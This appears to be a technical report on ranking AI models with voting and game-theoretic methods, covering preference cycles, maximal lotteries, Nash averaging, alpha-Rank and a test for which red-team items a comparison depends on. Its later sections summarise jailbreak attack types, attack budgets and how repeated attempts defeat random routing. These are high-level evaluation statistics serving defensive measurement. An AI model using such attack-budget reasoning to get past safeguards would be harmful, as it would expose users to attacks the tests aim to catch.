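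Pokharel and colleagues also found that the judges' cycle rate stayed roughly constant as the number of households or patients grew, but this is weak evidence about whether the judges followed a Bradley-Terry model. In such a model with equally spaced items, adding items makes cycles rarer, because most pairs are then far apart and easy to judge, so they concluded that the judges did not behave like the model. Their smaller sets, however, were random samples from the larger ones. The expected share of cyclic triples in a random sample is about the same as in the full set, whatever process produced the comparisons, so the rate would have stayed roughly constant even if the judges had followed a Bradley-Terry model exactly.

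### Cycles between metrics

Cycles can also appear without a judge's preferences when an evaluator combines several metrics. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined results from HELM, a public evaluation framework, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. They gave each metric one vote, so that one model beats another if it does better on more metrics. In formal logic, three models had these results:

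| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy is better, as are shorter times and outputs. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The models do differ, but the cycle also depends on weighting the three metrics equally. The output lengths differ by at most one byte, which few users would care about. Without length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, the other two pairs tie, and there is no cycle.

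Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. HELM covers 23 models, which make 1,771 groups of three, and the search tried all 20 ways to choose three metrics from a list of six. That gives up to 35,420 chances to find a cycle in each subject, so even a low rate of cycles would produce at least one in most subjects.

Among many fixed combinations of three models and three metrics, only 1.7% produced a cycle, compared with 5.6% for random rankings. But this figure probably understates how often metrics conflict, because 16 of the 20 sets of three metrics in that analysis included at least two measures of accuracy. When two of the three metrics agree, they always form a majority, whatever the third shows.

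A more demanding test used accuracy, time and output length to compare 83 sets of models of various sizes on all 57 subjects. Of the 4,731 resulting tables, 19% contained a cycle, but 84% had a Condorcet winner because some of the cycles involved only lower-ranked models. Conflicting metrics produced cycles more often in a separate collection of results for seven classification algorithms on 80 datasets. The metrics were accuracy and two kinds of running time, and half of the tables contained a cycle. Another collection covered six algorithms on 63 datasets and used accuracy and two measures of robustness, which are more closely related. Only 12 of its tables contained a cycle, and 60 had a Condorcet winner.

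None of this means that the models would form a cycle on accuracy alone, since right-or-wrong answers to the same questions rule that out.

### Evaluations without cycles

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, looked for cycles and found none. Four models read 253 exchanges between investors and Japanese companies and classified each company's response on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. The models were compared in 45 evaluation settings, which combined five versions of the instructions, three temperatures (which control how random a model's output is) and three metrics. Each setting counted as one vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the others in 67% to 82% of settings. GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3, and Gemini beat Qwen3.

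The study is weak evidence that cycles are rare, although Claude's lead was fairly consistent across settings. A cycle was possible, since different settings can favour different models. However, four models make only four groups of three, and there would be no cycle 37.5% of the time even if a coin flip decided every pair. The 45 settings are also not independent, because they all use the same 253 exchanges. In the main setting, accuracy ranged only from 54.2% to 61.7%, and no difference between two models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

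A clear safety order can be even weaker evidence. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary programming requests led models to write code containing links to scam sites. They collected 1,377 prompts that had produced such code from all four models in a first round and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Depending on the model, between 12.9% and 47.3% of the answers were malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the safest and GPT-5 came second, both with a statistically significant advantage, while the last four models were roughly level.

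Because these results are pass/fail, they can't form a cycle as long as all the models answered the same prompts once each. Significance testing can turn a small lead into a tie but can't reverse it, so it can't create a cycle either. The order therefore shows only which models resisted more often on these prompts.

None of the cycles described above comes from a red-team suite. These suites usually use a pass/fail format, which would hide a cycle even if models had quite different weaknesses. Comparing each pair of models by which one does better on more of the eleven MLCommons hazards would be a more informative check, but with only 24 prompts per hazard, some of the wins could easily be due to chance.

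## Naming winners when no model beats all others

When the best models form a cycle, an evaluator can still report them together as a set of winners and leave out the rest. The simplest ways of drawing the line use only the win relation. Take four models with these results:

| | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | B, D | C |
| Model B | C, D | A |
| Model C | A | B, D |
| Model D | C | A, B |

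Every model loses at least once, so there is no Condorcet winner. The top cycle is the set of models that can reach every other model through a chain of wins. Here A beats B, B beats D, D beats C, and C beats A, so each model can reach the others and the top cycle contains all four.

The uncovered set is often smaller. Model X covers model Y if X beats Y and also beats every model that Y beats. B covers D because B beats both D and C, the only model that D beats. Nothing covers A, B or C, so these three form the uncovered set. For example, C beats A but doesn't cover it, because A beats B and C doesn't. As a check, an uncovered model can reach any other through a chain of one or two wins, whereas D needs three to reach B (D beats C, C beats A, and A beats B).

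If there is a Condorcet winner, both sets contain only that model. Alqithami (2026), in *Soft Tournament Equilibrium*, shows that a missing comparison can greatly affect which models the sets contain. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and nobody has compared A with C. Both sets contain only A if A would beat C, and all three models if C would beat A.

### Sets from uncertain win rates

A win relation counts a win rate of 51% as a win and 49% as a loss, so a few votes can change which models belong to either set. Alqithami's method instead replaces each win or loss with a number between 0 and 1 that rises gradually with the win rate. It scores each chain of wins by its weakest win, using a smoothed minimum, and then takes a smoothed maximum over all chains. A similar calculation replaces the test for covering. Each model gets a score between 0 and 1 for each set. Because these scores change gradually,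 a developer can use them to train a neural network that predicts win rates from incomplete results, rewarding the network for getting the whole set right.

With smoothing, a model can score higher than the Condorcet winner. Suppose that A beats both B and C 50.1% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but with the amount of smoothing in Alqithami's experiments, B gets a higher uncovered-set score.

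The main tests used artificial data with 24 competitors, where the correct uncovered set was known. Alqithami gave every method the same computing time and measured the overlap between the predicted and correct sets with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The smoothed scores did about 0.013 worse than networks that predicted membership directly, a difference that could be due to chance. A new experiment kept the smoothed scores for training but applied the ordinary definition of the uncovered set to the predicted win rates. This version scored 0.668, against 0.633 and 0.629 for the two direct networks, but it found exactly the right set in only 1.2% of cases, fewer than either direct network.

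On real rankings, a simpler method worked better than the smoothed scores. It draws many win relations that are plausible given the counts and records how often each competitor is in the uncovered set. Alqithami tested both methods on twelve collections of rankings, three from elections and nine from races, trying to recover each collection's uncovered set from a random quarter of its rankings. The simpler method reached an F1 score of 0.78 and found the exact set 32% of the time, compared with 0.65 and 10% for the smoothed scores. Alqithami did not test either method on the preferences of judge models. For now, an evaluator with a table of win counts has little reason to use the smoothed scores.

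### Maximal lotteries

The model-against-model game gives each model a weight as well as a place inside or outside the set. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, apply it to language models. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons in which model $i$ beats model $j$. The win margin is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - w_{ji}}{w_{ij} + w_{ji}},$$

so a win rate of 70% gives a margin of 0.4. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ over the models for which

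$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every model } j.$$

No model beats the lottery in expectation, so no mixture of models does either. Such a lottery always exists by von Neumann's theorem.

If A is a Condorcet winner, every other model has a negative margin against it, so the condition for opponent A can hold only if the lottery puts all its weight on A. Conversely, a lottery can put all its weight on one model only if that model loses to no other model.

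In the earlier cycle, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The margins are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the three conditions are

$$0.2\,p_C \ge 0.4\,p_B, \qquad 0.4\,p_A \ge 0.2\,p_C, \qquad 0.2\,p_B \ge 0.2\,p_A.$$

Together they imply that $p_C \ge 2p_B \ge 2p_A \ge p_C$, so all the terms are equal. The weights are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.5 for C.

C gets the most weight because A's win over B is the largest in the cycle. If the weights were equal, an opponent could gain an advantage by always choosing A, which beats B by a lot and loses to C by a little. Moving weight to C removes this advantage. In any cycle of three, each model's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

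The weights therefore depend on how one measures the size of a win:

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Log-odds | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Win margin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cube of the win margin | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

With three models in a cycle, all three stay in the support on any of these scales. With four models, the support can depend on the scale. Suppose the four models at the start of this section took seven items, A beat B on six of them, and every other win was by four items to three. (This happens if three items rank the models A, B, D, C; two rank them C, D, A, B; one ranks them B, D, C, A; and one ranks them C, A, D, B.) If the payoffs record only wins and losses, A, B and C get a third each. If they record win margins, A, C and D get a third each. B drops out because of its heavy loss to A, and D takes its place even though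 B covers D.

One argument for using margins is that if two test suites separately lead to the same lottery, one would expect the combined suite to lead to it too. Maximal lotteries have this property, known as population consistency. When every item ranks all the models, margins counted in items add up when the suites merge, so a lottery whose average margin against each model is at least zero in both suites also meets that condition in the combined suite. Cubed margins and log-odds don't add up in this way. Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that maximal lotteries are the only method, under some basic conditions, that combines population consistency with a sensible treatment of near-copies. If several models have the same results against all outsiders, they must divide their joint weight as they would if no other models were included. The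 proof assumes that every item ranks all the models, so it doesn't directly cover leaderboards on which each vote compares only two.

### Nash averaging

Kreweras proposed a version of the lottery based only on wins and losses in 1965, and Fishburn introduced the version that uses margins in 1984. Brandl and Brandt list three groups who rediscovered Kreweras's version in the 1990s. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied the same kind of game to the evaluation of AI systems, under the name Nash averaging. Their method uses log-odds as payoffs, adds a rule for choosing one equilibrium when there are several, and gives every model a rating.

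When there are several equilibria, Nash averaging takes the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. There can be several when, for example, two models are copies of each other. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a cycle of A, B and C in which every win has log-odds of 4.6, or a win rate of 99%. At equilibrium, each model gets a third of the weight. If a copy of C joins, any split of C's third between the two copies is an equilibrium, and Nash averaging gives each copy a sixth.

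There is always exactly one such equilibrium. The conditions for an equilibrium are linear, so the midpoint of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Entropy is strictly concave, so if two different equilibria shared the highest entropy, their midpoint would have even higher entropy, which is impossible.

A model's rating is then its expected payoff against this equilibrium:

$$n_i = \sum_j \ell_{ij}\, p^*_j.$$

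As in any equilibrium, all choices in the support score the value of the game. Here that value is zero, so all models in the support score zero, and models outside it score zero or less. In the example with two copies of C, plain averages of the log-odds would give B 1.15 and A −1.15 only because C counts twice. Nash averaging still gives every model zero.

Log-odds cause a practical problem when one side always wins. In the cycle of Go programs, AlphaGo's policy version beat Zen in 100% of games, so the log-odds are infinite. Win margins give weights of 0.625 to the value version, 0.25 to Zen and 0.125 to the policy version. To use log-odds, an evaluator must cap the win rate. The value version's weight is 0.79 with a cap of 99% and 0.85 with a cap of 99.9%. The Nash averages are zero in either case. Because the weights vary with these choices, there is good reason to report which programs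 are in the support and to be careful with the exact weights.

### Alpha-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) instead ranks models by how well they would survive in competition. It starts with a population whose members all use the same model. Occasionally, one member switches to another model at random, and the new model either spreads to the whole population or dies out. It is more likely to spread if it does better than the current model, and the parameter α controls how strongly this matters. The method then ranks models by the share of time the population spends on each in the long run.

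*α^α-Rank* (2019) explains that when α is large, a worse model almost never replaces a better one. The population then moves only from a model to one that beats it. If every pair has a winner, the population eventually enters the top cycle and stays there. For the four models above, the long-run shares are 40% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D. These shares give a complete ranking, but they depend only on which model wins each pair, so A's win over B by six items to one counts no more than any other win. In a cycle of three models, each gets a third.

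Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend their method partly because finding a Nash equilibrium is very hard in general games. That advantage matters little in the model-against-model game, since linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games quickly. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish ratings based on a model's probability, such as those of alpha-Rank, from ratings based on its payoff, such as Nash averages. Their own method is based on payoffs and also handles games with more than two players, such as two models and a prompt.

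### The case for voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat every task as a voter that ranks the models, which lets an evaluator choose among existing voting methods by their properties. Maximal lotteries are one of these methods. The comparison in Lanctot and colleagues includes the following:

| Method | A Condorcet winner always comes first | Protection against clones | Population consistency |
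|---|---|---|---|
| Borda: points for each place in a ranking | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland: score based on pairwise wins | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs: accept the largest wins first and skip any that would complete a cycle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only method with all three properties must be able to return a lottery. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no method that simply names winners can have both the first and third properties, and Brandl and Brandt proved the same for the second and third.

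Lanctot and colleagues object to Nash averaging because it needs scores that are comparable across tasks, ignores most of the tasks, and can give different results when other models join. All three objections are about the models-against-items game, in which an opponent picks the tasks. Their evidence includes the scores of eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, where Rainbow was the Condorcet winner and came first under all nine voting methods they tried. With the raw scores, Nash averaging would have used only the skiing game, because scores in that game are below −10,000. After they rescaled every game to run from 0 to 1, Rainbow tied with three other programs, and only four games had any weight. When they added a human player and a random one, the human replaced one of the programs in the tie.

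They found something similar for 25 language models on the eight tasks of AgentBench, which include operating a database and shopping on the web. GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner, but Nash averaging rated it level with GPT-3.5 Turbo because the method put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 wasn't the best.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone who wants a model for everyday work probably cares about all eight tasks, so the tie would mislead them. In red-teaming, however, attackers look for a model's weakest point, so an evaluator may want a method that concentrates on it. According to Marris and colleagues, the main disadvantage of voting methods is that they ignore the strength of each comparison.

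To get a full ranking from maximal lotteries, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners, solve the game again for the remaining models and repeat. On AgentBench, each of the first six rounds had a single winner. The seventh gave ChatGLM a probability of about 56% and Google's text-bison-001 about 44%, so the two share a level in the ranking. This is useful because it shows where the order is clear.

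They also tested how well some of the methods predict results, using about 31,000 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players. Copeland's voting method predicted the order of the players in new games better than Elo did, even though Elo is designed to predict results. Borda's voting method did worse than Elo.

### When users want a single model

All these methods can return a probability distribution over models, which is little use to a buyer, who usually needs one model. Often, though, the distribution puts all its weight on a single model. Khalaf and colleagues found this when they computed the maximal lottery for votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the weight. Even without a Condorcet winner, the list of models tends to be short. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites simulated elections with up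 to 30 candidates in which lotteries gave a positive probability to fewer than four candidates on average. Language models may behave differently from simulated candidates.

The most natural use of the support, which Khalaf and colleagues call a "top tier", is as a shortlist. A buyer can ignore the weights and look more closely at the models on the list.

The weights matter if the lottery serves as a routing policy. Brandl and colleagues point out that one can read the probabilities as shares of time or money. In the cycle above, a company could send a quarter of its requests to A, a quarter to B and half to C. If its users' preferences match the data, they would on average prefer these answers to those of any single model at least half the time. Khalaf and colleagues show that the linear program can include a limit on average cost. They also propose a version that maximises the worst result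 across groups of users, because the weights can shift when the mix of users changes. With LMArena votes grouped by language, this version spread the weight over four models.

Random routing is riskier in safety applications. Suppose an attack always works on A and never on B or C. A router that sends A a quarter of the requests withstands a single attempt 75% of the time, but an attacker who tries ten times gets through with 94% probability. A lottery that does well against every rival on single comparisons can therefore be a poor defence, so for a red-team suite it is safer to read the lottery as a shortlist.

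Choosing one model from the shortlist requires a further criterion. One option is to pick the model with the highest win rate in its worst pairing. In the cycle of 70%, 60% and 60%, this rules out B, which wins only 30% of its comparisons with A. A and C both win 40% in their worst pairing, but A has the better average win rate, 55% against 50%. A is therefore the best choice by this criterion, although the lottery gives C twice as much weight. Picking the model with the largest weight would be a mistake, because C's weight comes from the margin between A and B.

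Other buyers might decide by price, or by resistance to the attacks they fear most. It's best to choose the criterion before seeing the results, because when the top models form a cycle, it's easy to find one that favours the model you already prefer.

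## Finding which test items are indispensable

A buyer who chooses a model for its resistance to attacks will want to know which attacks the comparison depends on. The models-against-items game, in which one player mixes models to get high scores and the other mixes items to get low ones, can answer this. Let $S_{ij}$ be the resistance score of model $i$ on item $j$, $x_i$ the probability of model $i$ and $y_j$ the weight of item $j$. As before, the model player solves

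$$\text{maximise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i S_{ij} \ge v \text{ for every item } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0,$$

and the item player solves the companion problem

$$\text{minimise } w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j S_{ij}\, y_j \le w \text{ for every model } i, \qquad \sum_j y_j = 1, \qquad y_j \ge 0.$$

The largest $v$ and the smallest $w$ both equal the value of the game.

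The second program makes sense even if nobody picks a model at random. Any set of item weights gives each model a weighted average score, and the item player chooses the weights that minimize the highest average. The value is therefore the highest average that any model reaches under the hardest weighting of the suite.

Take three models and four items:

| | I1 | I2 | I3 | I4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
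| Model A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Each model has one attack that it withstands only 20% of the time. If the model player chooses each model with probability 1/3, the expected score is 0.6 on I1, I2 and I3 and 0.9 on I4, so the value of the game is at least 0.6. If the item player chooses I1, I2 and I3 with probability 1/3 each, every model's expected score is 0.6, so the value is also at most 0.6 and must be exactly 0.6. A company that deploys only one of these models is guaranteed a score of only 0.2, because an attacker who knows which model it is can use the attack it withstands least often.

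No other item weights are optimal. Model A's weighted score is $0.8 - 0.6y_1 + 0.1y_4$, which is at most 0.6 only if $y_1 \ge 1/3 + y_4/6$. The same holds for $y_2$ with model B and $y_3$ with model C. Adding the three conditions gives $y_1 + y_2 + y_3 \ge 1 + y_4/2$, but all the weights sum to 1. So I4 must have weight 0 and the other items must have weight 1/3 each.

The game can single out items even in a pass/fail suite, where cycles are impossible. If each of three models fails a different item and passes all the rest, every pair of models ties with one win each, but the game still gives each of the three failed items a third of the weight.

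### The removal test

An item is indispensable if removing it alone changes the value of the game, and redundant otherwise. Without I1, model A scores at least 0.8 on every remaining item, and the value rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Removing I2 or I3 has the same effect, with model B or C in A's place. Removing I4 leaves the value at 0.6, so I4 is redundant.

An item is indispensable exactly when every optimal item strategy gives it positive weight. The proof starts from the fact that removing an item takes an option away from the item player, so the value of the game can't fall.

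- Suppose some optimal strategy gives the item no weight. The item player can still use that strategy after the removal, so the value stays the same and the item is redundant.
- Suppose instead that the value stays the same after the removal. The item player's best strategy in the smaller game then achieves the original value without the item, so it is also optimal in the full game. Hence some optimal strategy gives the item no weight.

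The test takes little computation. An evaluator solves the game once and notes which items have positive weight. All the others are redundant, because the solution is an optimal strategy that doesn't use them. The evaluator then removes each weighted item in turn, solves the game again and checks whether the value has risen.

In AgentBench, the web shopping task is indispensable for the set of models that Lanctot and colleagues analyzed. With each task scaled from 0 to 1, they found a game value of 0.889. Web shopping was the only task on which GPT-4 wasn't the best, so without it GPT-4 would score 1 on every task and the value would rise to 1.

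An item's weight is a poor guide to how much the item matters. In the first table of this report, item 1 has a weight of 0.70 and item 3 has a weight of 0.30. Removing item 1 raises the value only from 85.06 to 85.31, because item 2 can largely replace it. Removing item 3 raises the value to 89, because model A then has no weak point.

A small weight does limit the effect of a removal. Suppose an optimal strategy gives item $j$ a weight $y_j$ below 1, and let $m_j$ be the lowest score of any model on that item. The item player can respond to the removal by enlarging all the other weights in proportion, so the value rises by at most

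$$\frac{y_j\,(v - m_j)}{1 - y_j}.$$

For I1 this gives 0.2, exactly the rise from 0.6 to 0.8. When the value is 0.6, an item with 1% of the weight can change it by at most about 0.006.

### Items that never get weight

One can often rule out an item without solving the game again. If an item's expected score against even one optimal strategy for the model player is above the value $v$, the item gets zero weight in every optimal item strategy. This result, known as complementary slackness, holds because an optimal model strategy guarantees an expected score of at least $v$ on every item, and the average of these scores under any optimal item strategy is exactly $v$. Giving positive weight to an item that scores above $v$ would raise the average above $v$. In the example, I4 scores 0.9 against the equal mixture of models, above the value of 0.6, so no optimal item strategy gives it weight.

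A score of exactly $v$ is less informative, because an item can score $v$ even if no optimal item strategy gives it weight. However, a stronger theorem about linear programs guarantees that for every item that never gets weight, some optimal model strategy scores above $v$ on it. Items fall into three groups: those with weight in every optimal item strategy, those with weight in only some, and those with weight in none. An evaluator can remove the whole last group at once without changing the value, because no optimal item strategy uses those items.

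### Copies and blends

The middle group is harder to handle. Suppose we add two items to the suite, where I5 is a clone of I1 and I6 is the average of I2 and I3.

| | I1 | I2 | I3 | I4 | I5 | I6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The value is still 0.6, because the item player could already produce the effect of both new items by mixing old ones. But the optimal weights are no longer unique. They now have to satisfy

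$$y_1 + y_5 = \tfrac13, \qquad y_2 + \tfrac12 y_6 = \tfrac13, \qquad y_3 + \tfrac12 y_6 = \tfrac13, \qquad y_4 = 0.$$

All of I1's weight can move to I5, or all of I5's to I1. I6 can have two thirds of the total weight, with none on I2 and I3, or it can have zero weight. Each item has zero weight in some optimal strategy, so no single item is indispensable.

Even so, the evaluator can't remove all the redundant items, because that would leave an empty suite. Keeping only I4 raises the value to 0.9, and removing just I1 and I5 raises it to 0.8, as does removing just I2 and I6. The evaluator can remove both I2 and I3 as long as I6 stays.

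A positive weight in one optimal strategy doesn't prove that an item is indispensable. The optimal strategy with the highest entropy, which Balduzzi and colleagues would choose, gives I1 and I5 a sixth each and I2, I3 and I6 two ninths each, yet all five items are redundant. A solver that stops at a corner of the set of optimal strategies may instead return a third each for I1, I2 and I3, which looks just like the original result.

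To shorten the suite safely, the evaluator has to remove one redundant item at a time and solve the game again after each removal. The order of removal affects how many items remain. Removing I6 first makes I2 and I3 indispensable, and three items remain at the end. If the evaluator removes I2 first, I3 can go as well, which leaves only I6 and either I1 or I5. To find the smallest possible set, the evaluator can add a yes-or-no variable for each item to the linear program and minimise the number of items used.

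A shorter suite with the same value can still be worse at comparing models. On I1 and I6 alone, models B and C have identical scores. The model player could then choose A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. This mixture still scores 0.6 on both items, but it would score 0.4 on I2, which the shorter suite omits.

### No more items than models

However long the suite is, some optimal item strategy uses no more items than there are models. To see why, let $m$ be the number of models, and suppose that an optimal strategy $y$ with the fewest possible items uses more than $m$. We can assume the value of the game is positive, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the optimal strategies.

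Now look for changes $d_j$ to the weights of the items in use that leave every model's score the same:

$$\sum_j S_{ij}\, d_j = 0 \quad \text{for every model } i.$$

These are $m$ equations with more than $m$ unknowns, so they have a solution other than zero. If the $d_j$ didn't add up to zero, one could choose their sign so that the total weight rises above 1 while the models' scores stay the same. Scaling the weights back down to a total of 1 would lower every positive score, and the highest would fall below the value, which is impossible. So the $d_j$ must add up to zero. The item player can then keep moving weight in the direction $d$ until the weight of one item reaches zero. The strategy is still optimal but uses fewer items, which contradicts the choice of $y$.

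An indispensable item has weight in every optimal strategy. At least one optimal strategy uses no more items than there are models, so there can't be more indispensable items than models. With eight models and the 264 prompts of the MLCommons suite, at most eight prompts can be indispensable, and at least 256 could be removed together without changing the game's value. This holds however carefully the developers wrote the prompts, so a redundant prompt is redundant only for the models tested. In the four-item example, adding a model that scored 0.9 on I1 to I3 and 0.1 on I4 would make I4 indispensable, with 27% of the weight.

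A single item can also be enough when there are many models. If every score is the model's skill minus the item's difficulty, the same item is hardest for every model, and the item player puts all its probability on that item. An item that every model always fails has a similar effect, because it brings the game's value to zero whatever else is in the suite.

### The Atari analysis of 2018

Balduzzi and colleagues applied this game to published results for 20 players on 54 Atari games, after rescaling each game to run from 0 to 1. Most of the players were learning programs, but there was also a human and a baseline that acted at random. Only five games had positive weight:

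| Game | Weight | Average score of all 20 players |
|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 0.318 | 0.370 |
| Centipede | 0.287 | 0.146 |
| Private Eye | 0.215 | 0.079 |
| Asterix | 0.133 | 0.166 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | about 0.05 | 0.074 |

Five players had positive probability, and all of them scored 0.354, the value of the game. One was the human, whose plain average was 0.470, far behind the best program's 0.755. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the programs of 2018 had not yet surpassed human players and looked better on average because the collection contained too many games that suited them. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on every game in the standard set of 57.

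Games that are hard for the average player do not always get weight. Asteroids had an average score of only 0.084 but got no weight because the mixture of top players scored 0.366 on it. Double Dunk was much easier for the average player but harder for that mixture.

The other 49 games get no weight in any optimal strategy, by complementary slackness, because the mixture of top players scored above 0.354 on all of them. The closest was Pitfall at 0.356, so a tiny change in the scores could have given it weight. Balduzzi and colleagues used a linear-programming solver that returned one equilibrium, and they did not test whether each of the five weighted games was indispensable. If the five-by-five table of the top players' scores on those games has an inverse, as is very likely for measured scores, then the weights are unique and all five games are indispensable.

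The later Atari analysis by Lanctot and colleagues shows how much the selection depends on which players are included. With only the eight programs, the weights were 0.36 for Assault, 0.29 for Boxing, 0.26 for Breakout and 0.09 for Venture. With the human and the random player added, they were 0.40 for Montezuma's Revenge, 0.39 for Breakout, 0.17 for Gopher and 0.03 for Asterix. Only Breakout was in both sets. Some of this change may come from the scaling. If a new player sets the lowest or highest score in a game, everyone else's rescaled score changes, so even a player too weak to enter the equilibrium can alter the weights.

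### Red-team suites and attempt budgets

No published study appears to have used this game to choose or weight the items of a red-team suite. The closest work uses games to train models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker model writes prompts and a defender model answers them. At equilibrium, the defender provably answers every prompt safely. The attacker's strategy is a distribution over prompts, much like the item weights, but it adapts to a single defender, so it can't be used to identify which items a comparison of several models depends on.

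*MAGIC* (2026) uses a sequential version in which the defender sees each prompt before responding, whereas the model player in the models-against-items game chooses without seeing the item. If a company's router could recognise each attack and send it to a model that handles it well, the guarantee in the four-item example would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

The game is easy to apply to published red-team results, but the answer can depend on how many attempts each attack gets. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 159 harmful requests with four kinds of attack. The models included the original Qwen3-8B and two versions of it with additional safety training, ThinkSafe and OPSA. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the percentage of attempts that the model withstood, and the second is the percentage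 of requests on which it withstood every attempt.

| | Human-written templates | Forced openings | Persuasion | Iterative search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 / 0 | 87.0 / 78.6 | 89.0 / 61.0 | 70.2 / 61.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 98.6 / 9.4 | 99.8 / 99.4 | 98.5 / 85.5 | 91.4 / 86.2 |
| OPSA | 99.3 / 38.4 | 100 / 100 | 99.0 / 91.2 | 87.2 / 84.3 |

With the first numbers, the item player puts all the weight on iterative search, the model player picks ThinkSafe, and the value is 91.4. With the second, the item player puts all the weight on human-written templates, the model player picks OPSA, and the value is 38.4. The indispensable attack and the best model both change, although the models' answers are the same.

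The second comparison is unfair because the attacks did not all get the same number of attempts. OPSA failed on only 0.7% of attempts with templates but on 61.6% of requests, which is possible only with more than 80 attempts per request. Fu and colleagues therefore compare per-request failure rates only within one kind of attack, where the number of attempts is fixed.

A small difference in budgets can change which items are indispensable. In the four-item example, suppose the attacker gets four independent attempts on I1 and one on each of the others. The scores on I1 fall from 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 to about 0.002, 0.41 and 0.41. I1 then receives all the weight, and I2 and I3 go from indispensable to redundant.

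Rescaling every item to run from 0 to 1, as the Atari analyses do, would make matters worse. Suppose the three models score 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 on I4 instead of 0.9 each. After rescaling, these scores become 0, 0.5 and 1, while those on I1 become 0, 1 and 1. I4 then looks at least as hard as I1 for every model, so it gets 40% of the weight and I1 gets none. Yet model A withstands I1 only 20% of the time, and every model scores at least 90% on I4.

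The objection to scaling is strong for collections like Atari, where the evaluator has to choose a scale. Resistance scores already share a unit, so they don't need rescaling. The evaluator still has to choose a budget, such as one or ten attempts per item, and apply it throughout. If nobody knows how persistent real attackers will be, it makes sense to run the removal test with several budgets and trust the items that are indispensable under all of them.

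### Whether copied items should count

In a plain average, entering an item twice doubles its weight. Adding I5 and I6 to the four-item suite lowers model A's average from 0.675 to 0.617 and those of B and C only to 0.667, although the two items add no new information about the models. In the game, all three still score 0.6. Balduzzi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since evaluators can include every item they have without checking for duplicates.

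Lanctot and colleagues object that ignoring copies gives the evaluator no way to express how important a task is. If a suite contains many similar prompts about weapons, its designers may have meant weapons to count for more. In voting theory, ignoring identical votes would defeat the purpose of holding a vote.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reply that protecting against copied models isn't enough when users submit the prompts. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The model had dropped well down the Elo ranking with 250 copies, but it stayed first in their equilibrium rankings even with 500. The copied prompts kept their ratings but received less weight. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place means little, but this doesn't explain why the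 copies lowered the model in the Elo ranking and not in the equilibrium rankings.

Liu and colleagues' game has three players, two choosing models and one choosing prompts. It rewards the prompt player for telling models apart instead of for low scores. The experiment therefore supports ignoring copies in general but doesn't test the game described here. The guarantee also covers only exact copies. They found that the rankings changed gradually with near-copies.

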